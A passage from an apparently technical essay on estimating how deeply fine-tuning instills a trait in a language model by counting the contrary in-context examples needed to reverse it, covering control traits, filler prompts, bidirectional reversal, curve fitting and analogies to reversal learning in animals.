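| Large, heavily trained | 6 | 36 | 4 | 3 |

The raw count ranks the small model's trait as the deepest, but the depth ratio correctly ranks the heavily trained large model's trait deepest and the other two equal.

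Measuring D directly from sampled answers gives a poor estimate when a trait nearly always appears, but it works well for the control trait, which appears in 88% of answers. An experimenter can then use the ratio of the counts to estimate D for the stronger, trained trait from the control's D.

An error in the control count carries over to the result. If the large model's control count could be anywhere from 3 to 5, its depth ratio could be from 2.7 to 3.5. A control with D = 3 would flip after 9 examples instead of 4, so an error of one example would matter less.

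### When the correction fails

The next table shows what happens if the experimenter calculates the ratio as before, with α = 0.5, but one of the assumptions is wrong. The true values of D for the trained trait are still 4 in the small model and 6 in the large, heavily trained one.

| Departure from the assumptions | Small model's counts | Ratio | Large model's counts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
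| None | 64 and 16 | 2 | 36 and 4 | 3 |
| The large model learns 1.5 times as much from examples against the trained trait | 64 and 16 | 2 | 16 and 4 | 2 |
| The large model has α = 0 | 64 and 16 | 2 | 6 and 2 | 1.7 |
| The control trait has D = 3 in the large model | 64 and 16 | 2 | 36 and 9 | 2 |
| The prompt layout adds 2 to the log-odds of both traits | 144 and 64 | 1.5 | 64 and 16 | 2 |

If the control's D differs between models, the experimenter can measure it with an empty prompt and correct for the difference. The filler prompts described below can detect a layout effect. If α differs, the experimenter can estimate it separately for each model. A wrong value of α matters less if the true value is the same for every model. For example, assuming no discount would give ratios of 4 and 9, which exaggerate the difference but keep the order.

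Unequal evidence rates are harder to correct for, because the control trait shows only how the model learns from examples about the control. If contrary examples were 1.5 times as strong for the trained trait as for the control in every model, the error would cancel when comparing models. The error distorts the comparison when the ratio between the two rates differs between models.

There is some evidence that learning ability changes with training. Arora and colleagues published the fitted learning efficiency, K, for Llama 3.1 8B before and after its instruction training.

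| Behaviour learned from examples | K before | K after |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| Judging common-sense claims | 0.399 | 0.222 |
| Logical reading questions | 0.033 | 1.539 |

K fell by almost the same proportion for psychopathy and Machiavellianism, so either would have been a reasonable control for the other. It fell further for narcissism. For the logical questions it rose 46-fold, so they would have been useless as a control for any of the personas.

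But K is only one part of γ. The other is how distinct the examples are, which probably also changed, since the fitted probability of in-character answers rose from about 0.6 to nearly 1. Arora and colleagues also give no margins of error for K. The figures are a reason to test the assumption of equal γ, but they don't show how far off it is.

They also suggest choosing a control that resembles the trained trait. But fine-tuning is more likely to change a similar trait too, so the experimenter should measure the control's D at every checkpoint and use several controls of different kinds. If the depth ratios vary greatly between controls, none of them is very reliable.

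### Matching the starting point

An experiment could also compare models of different sizes at checkpoints where the trained trait has the same D. Any difference in their counts must then come from γ or α. The small model and the lightly trained large one both have D = 4, but the small one flips after 64 examples and the large one after 16. With α = 0.5, the large model's γ must be twice the small one's. If the large model also learns twice as fast on the unrelated task, learning ability explains the whole gap.

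The models have to be closely matched. At a true D of 2, a sample of 400 answers gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.7 to 2.3. If two models that seemed matched were at opposite ends of that interval, one would need 1.8 times as many examples as the other. With 2,000 answers, the factor falls to about 1.3. Matching therefore works best early in fine-tuning, before the trait appears in nearly every answer.

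Activation steering could match the models without more training, because Bigelow and colleagues found that moderate steering shifts the log-odds by a constant. An experimenter could steer the original model until it shows the trait as often as the fine-tuned one, then give both the same contrary examples. If the fine-tuned model needs more of them, training has probably changed more than its starting preference. This inference holds only if steering doesn't change γ or α. Bigelow and colleagues' results support this condition for untuned models within a limited range of steering strengths.

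### Filler and layout

Some of the effect of contrary examples comes from the length and layout of the prompt. In *Chunky Post-Training*, ten examples of a model wrongly rejecting true statements reduced that habit more than one example of correct behaviour did. The paper suggests this probably happened because the model had learned the habit from single questions, so adding earlier turns made the conversation less like its training.

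The experiment therefore needs filler prompts with as many turns and tokens as the contrary ones. Suppose a trait starts at log-odds of 4 and falls to 2.5 after 16 filler exchanges, but to zero after 16 contrary examples. Filler alone lowers the log-odds by 1.5, so the content of the contrary examples accounts for only 2.5 of the total fall of 4. With α = 0.5, the total fall would give γ = 1, while the part due to content gives γ = 0.625.

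Neutral filler is hard to find. If the trained trait is a persona, an ordinary assistant's answer to almost any question is some evidence against it. Arithmetic questions answered with only a number would be safer, because a historical figure and an assistant would give the same answers. Comparing the filler with plain text of the same length, placed before the question, would show how much of the filler's effect comes from having earlier turns at all.

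Since format can change a count greatly, every copy should also receive its examples in several layouts, including one that resembles the fine-tuning data and one that does not. The important result is whether the checkpoints keep the same order across layouts, even though the counts may well differ. An order that holds in only one layout may reflect how closely the trait is tied to that layout in each checkpoint.

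### Reversing in both directions

The number of examples needed to reverse a trait in one direction depends on both the fine-tuning and the model's earlier leaning. To separate the two, the experimenter can train one copy of the model towards trait A and another towards its opposite, B, and then reverse each copy with examples of the opposite trait. The Yes/No questions that Bigelow and colleagues used would suit this well, since the same statements can be used in both directions with the answers swapped.

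Suppose the original model leans towards A by 1 on the log-odds scale, and fine-tuning shifts one copy by 4 towards A and another by 4 towards B. The first copy then has D = 5 and the second has D = 3. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, they flip after 25 and 9 examples. The square roots of these counts are 5 and 3, so their average, 4, is the effect of fine-tuning, and half their difference, 1, is the original leaning.

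This calculation assumes that examples of A and B are equally strong evidence. If examples of B were twice as strong, the copy trained on A would switch to B after only about 6 examples, and would seem less deeply trained than the copy trained on B. An experimenter could check this assumption with the original model, which should move from A to B after one example if the evidence is equally strong, although such a small count is hard to measure.

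### Fitting whole curves

Each of these controls is more informative when the experimenter fits whole curves instead of recording where they cross one half. A single model can describe all the measurements:

Log-odds of the contrary behaviour = −D(size, training) + γ(size, training) × N^(1−α(size))

The brackets show what each term may depend on. The experimenter fits one version in which training changes only D, another in which it changes only γ, and a third in which it changes both, then tests how well each predicts results left out of the fitting, such as all those from one checkpoint. If letting γ change with training doesn't improve the predictions, there is little reason to think that fine-tuning altered how the model learns from these examples. Fitting curves also lets the experimenter use data from traits that never flip within the tested range, though D, γ and α may be poorly determined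 for them.

The results need margins of error, and Kaplan's methods for detecting changes in a model's behaviour would work well here. He wrote six paraphrases of most of his test questions. Answers to paraphrases tend to agree, so treating them as independent would make the results look more precise than they are. He therefore treated each original question and its paraphrases as one unit when estimating uncertainty. He also found that most of the noise came from the tested model's variability rather than from the model judging the answers, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would.

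Kaplan's method begins with a *null test*, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. It then measures models with known amounts of harmful training. A study of shots-to-flip could likewise test its fitting procedure on two copies of a model, one steered to a higher D and the other trained to ignore examples, which lowers γ. If the procedure can't identify which copy has the higher D and which has the lower γ, its estimates for models where these values are unknown can't be trusted.

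When Kaplan finds no change, he also reports how large a change could have gone undetected. This matters here because, if learning ability dominates, the counts will barely change with training, and an experiment too noisy to detect a rise would seem to confirm that hypothesis. The experimenter should decide in advance how small a rise to treat as none, perhaps 20%, and accept the hypothesis only if the whole confidence interval lies below that.

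### Reversal learning in animals

Psychologists have faced a similar problem when comparing how quickly animals give up a learned choice. The animal first learns which of two objects brings food, and then the experimenter switches the reward to the other object. Duane Rumbaugh gave different species the same starting point by switching the reward only when an animal reached a set accuracy, either 67% or 84%. His *transfer index* is accuracy after the switch divided by accuracy before it.

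*Age effects on transfer index performance and executive control in baboons* (Bonté, Kemp and Fagot, 2014) found that 19 baboons had an average index of 1.05 at the lower standard and 0.80 at the higher. But accuracy after reversal barely differed, at 70% and 67%, so most of the fall came from dividing by a higher accuracy before reversal. *Linking cognition to ecology in wild sympatric mouse lemur species* found essentially no correlation between the index, which is a corrected measure, and the raw number of trials needed to reverse.

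More training can speed up reversal. In *More rapid reversal learning following overtraining in the rat*, Dhawan, Tait and Brown (2019) gave half their rats 30 extra trials after they had learned which bowl held food. These rats reversed in 11.2 trials on average, compared with 16.5 for the others. They stuck with the old choice longer at first, making 3.9 errors before their first correct response instead of 1.6, but then needed far fewer trials to settle on the new one. This is probably because overtraining had taught them which cue to attend to. In a thesis, Jennifer Fidura notes that many studies have failed to find the effect, and that rats generally show it in visual tasks but not in spatial ones.

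A language model could behave similarly if fine-tuning raised both D and γ. With α = 0.5, a checkpoint with D = 4 and γ = 1 flips after 16 examples, while a later one with D = 6 and γ = 2 flips after 9. After one example, the later checkpoint still shows the trait in 98% of answers, compared with 95% for the earlier one. The curves cross at four examples. Beyond that, the later checkpoint shows the trait less often, so it seems less deeply trained even though it has had more training.
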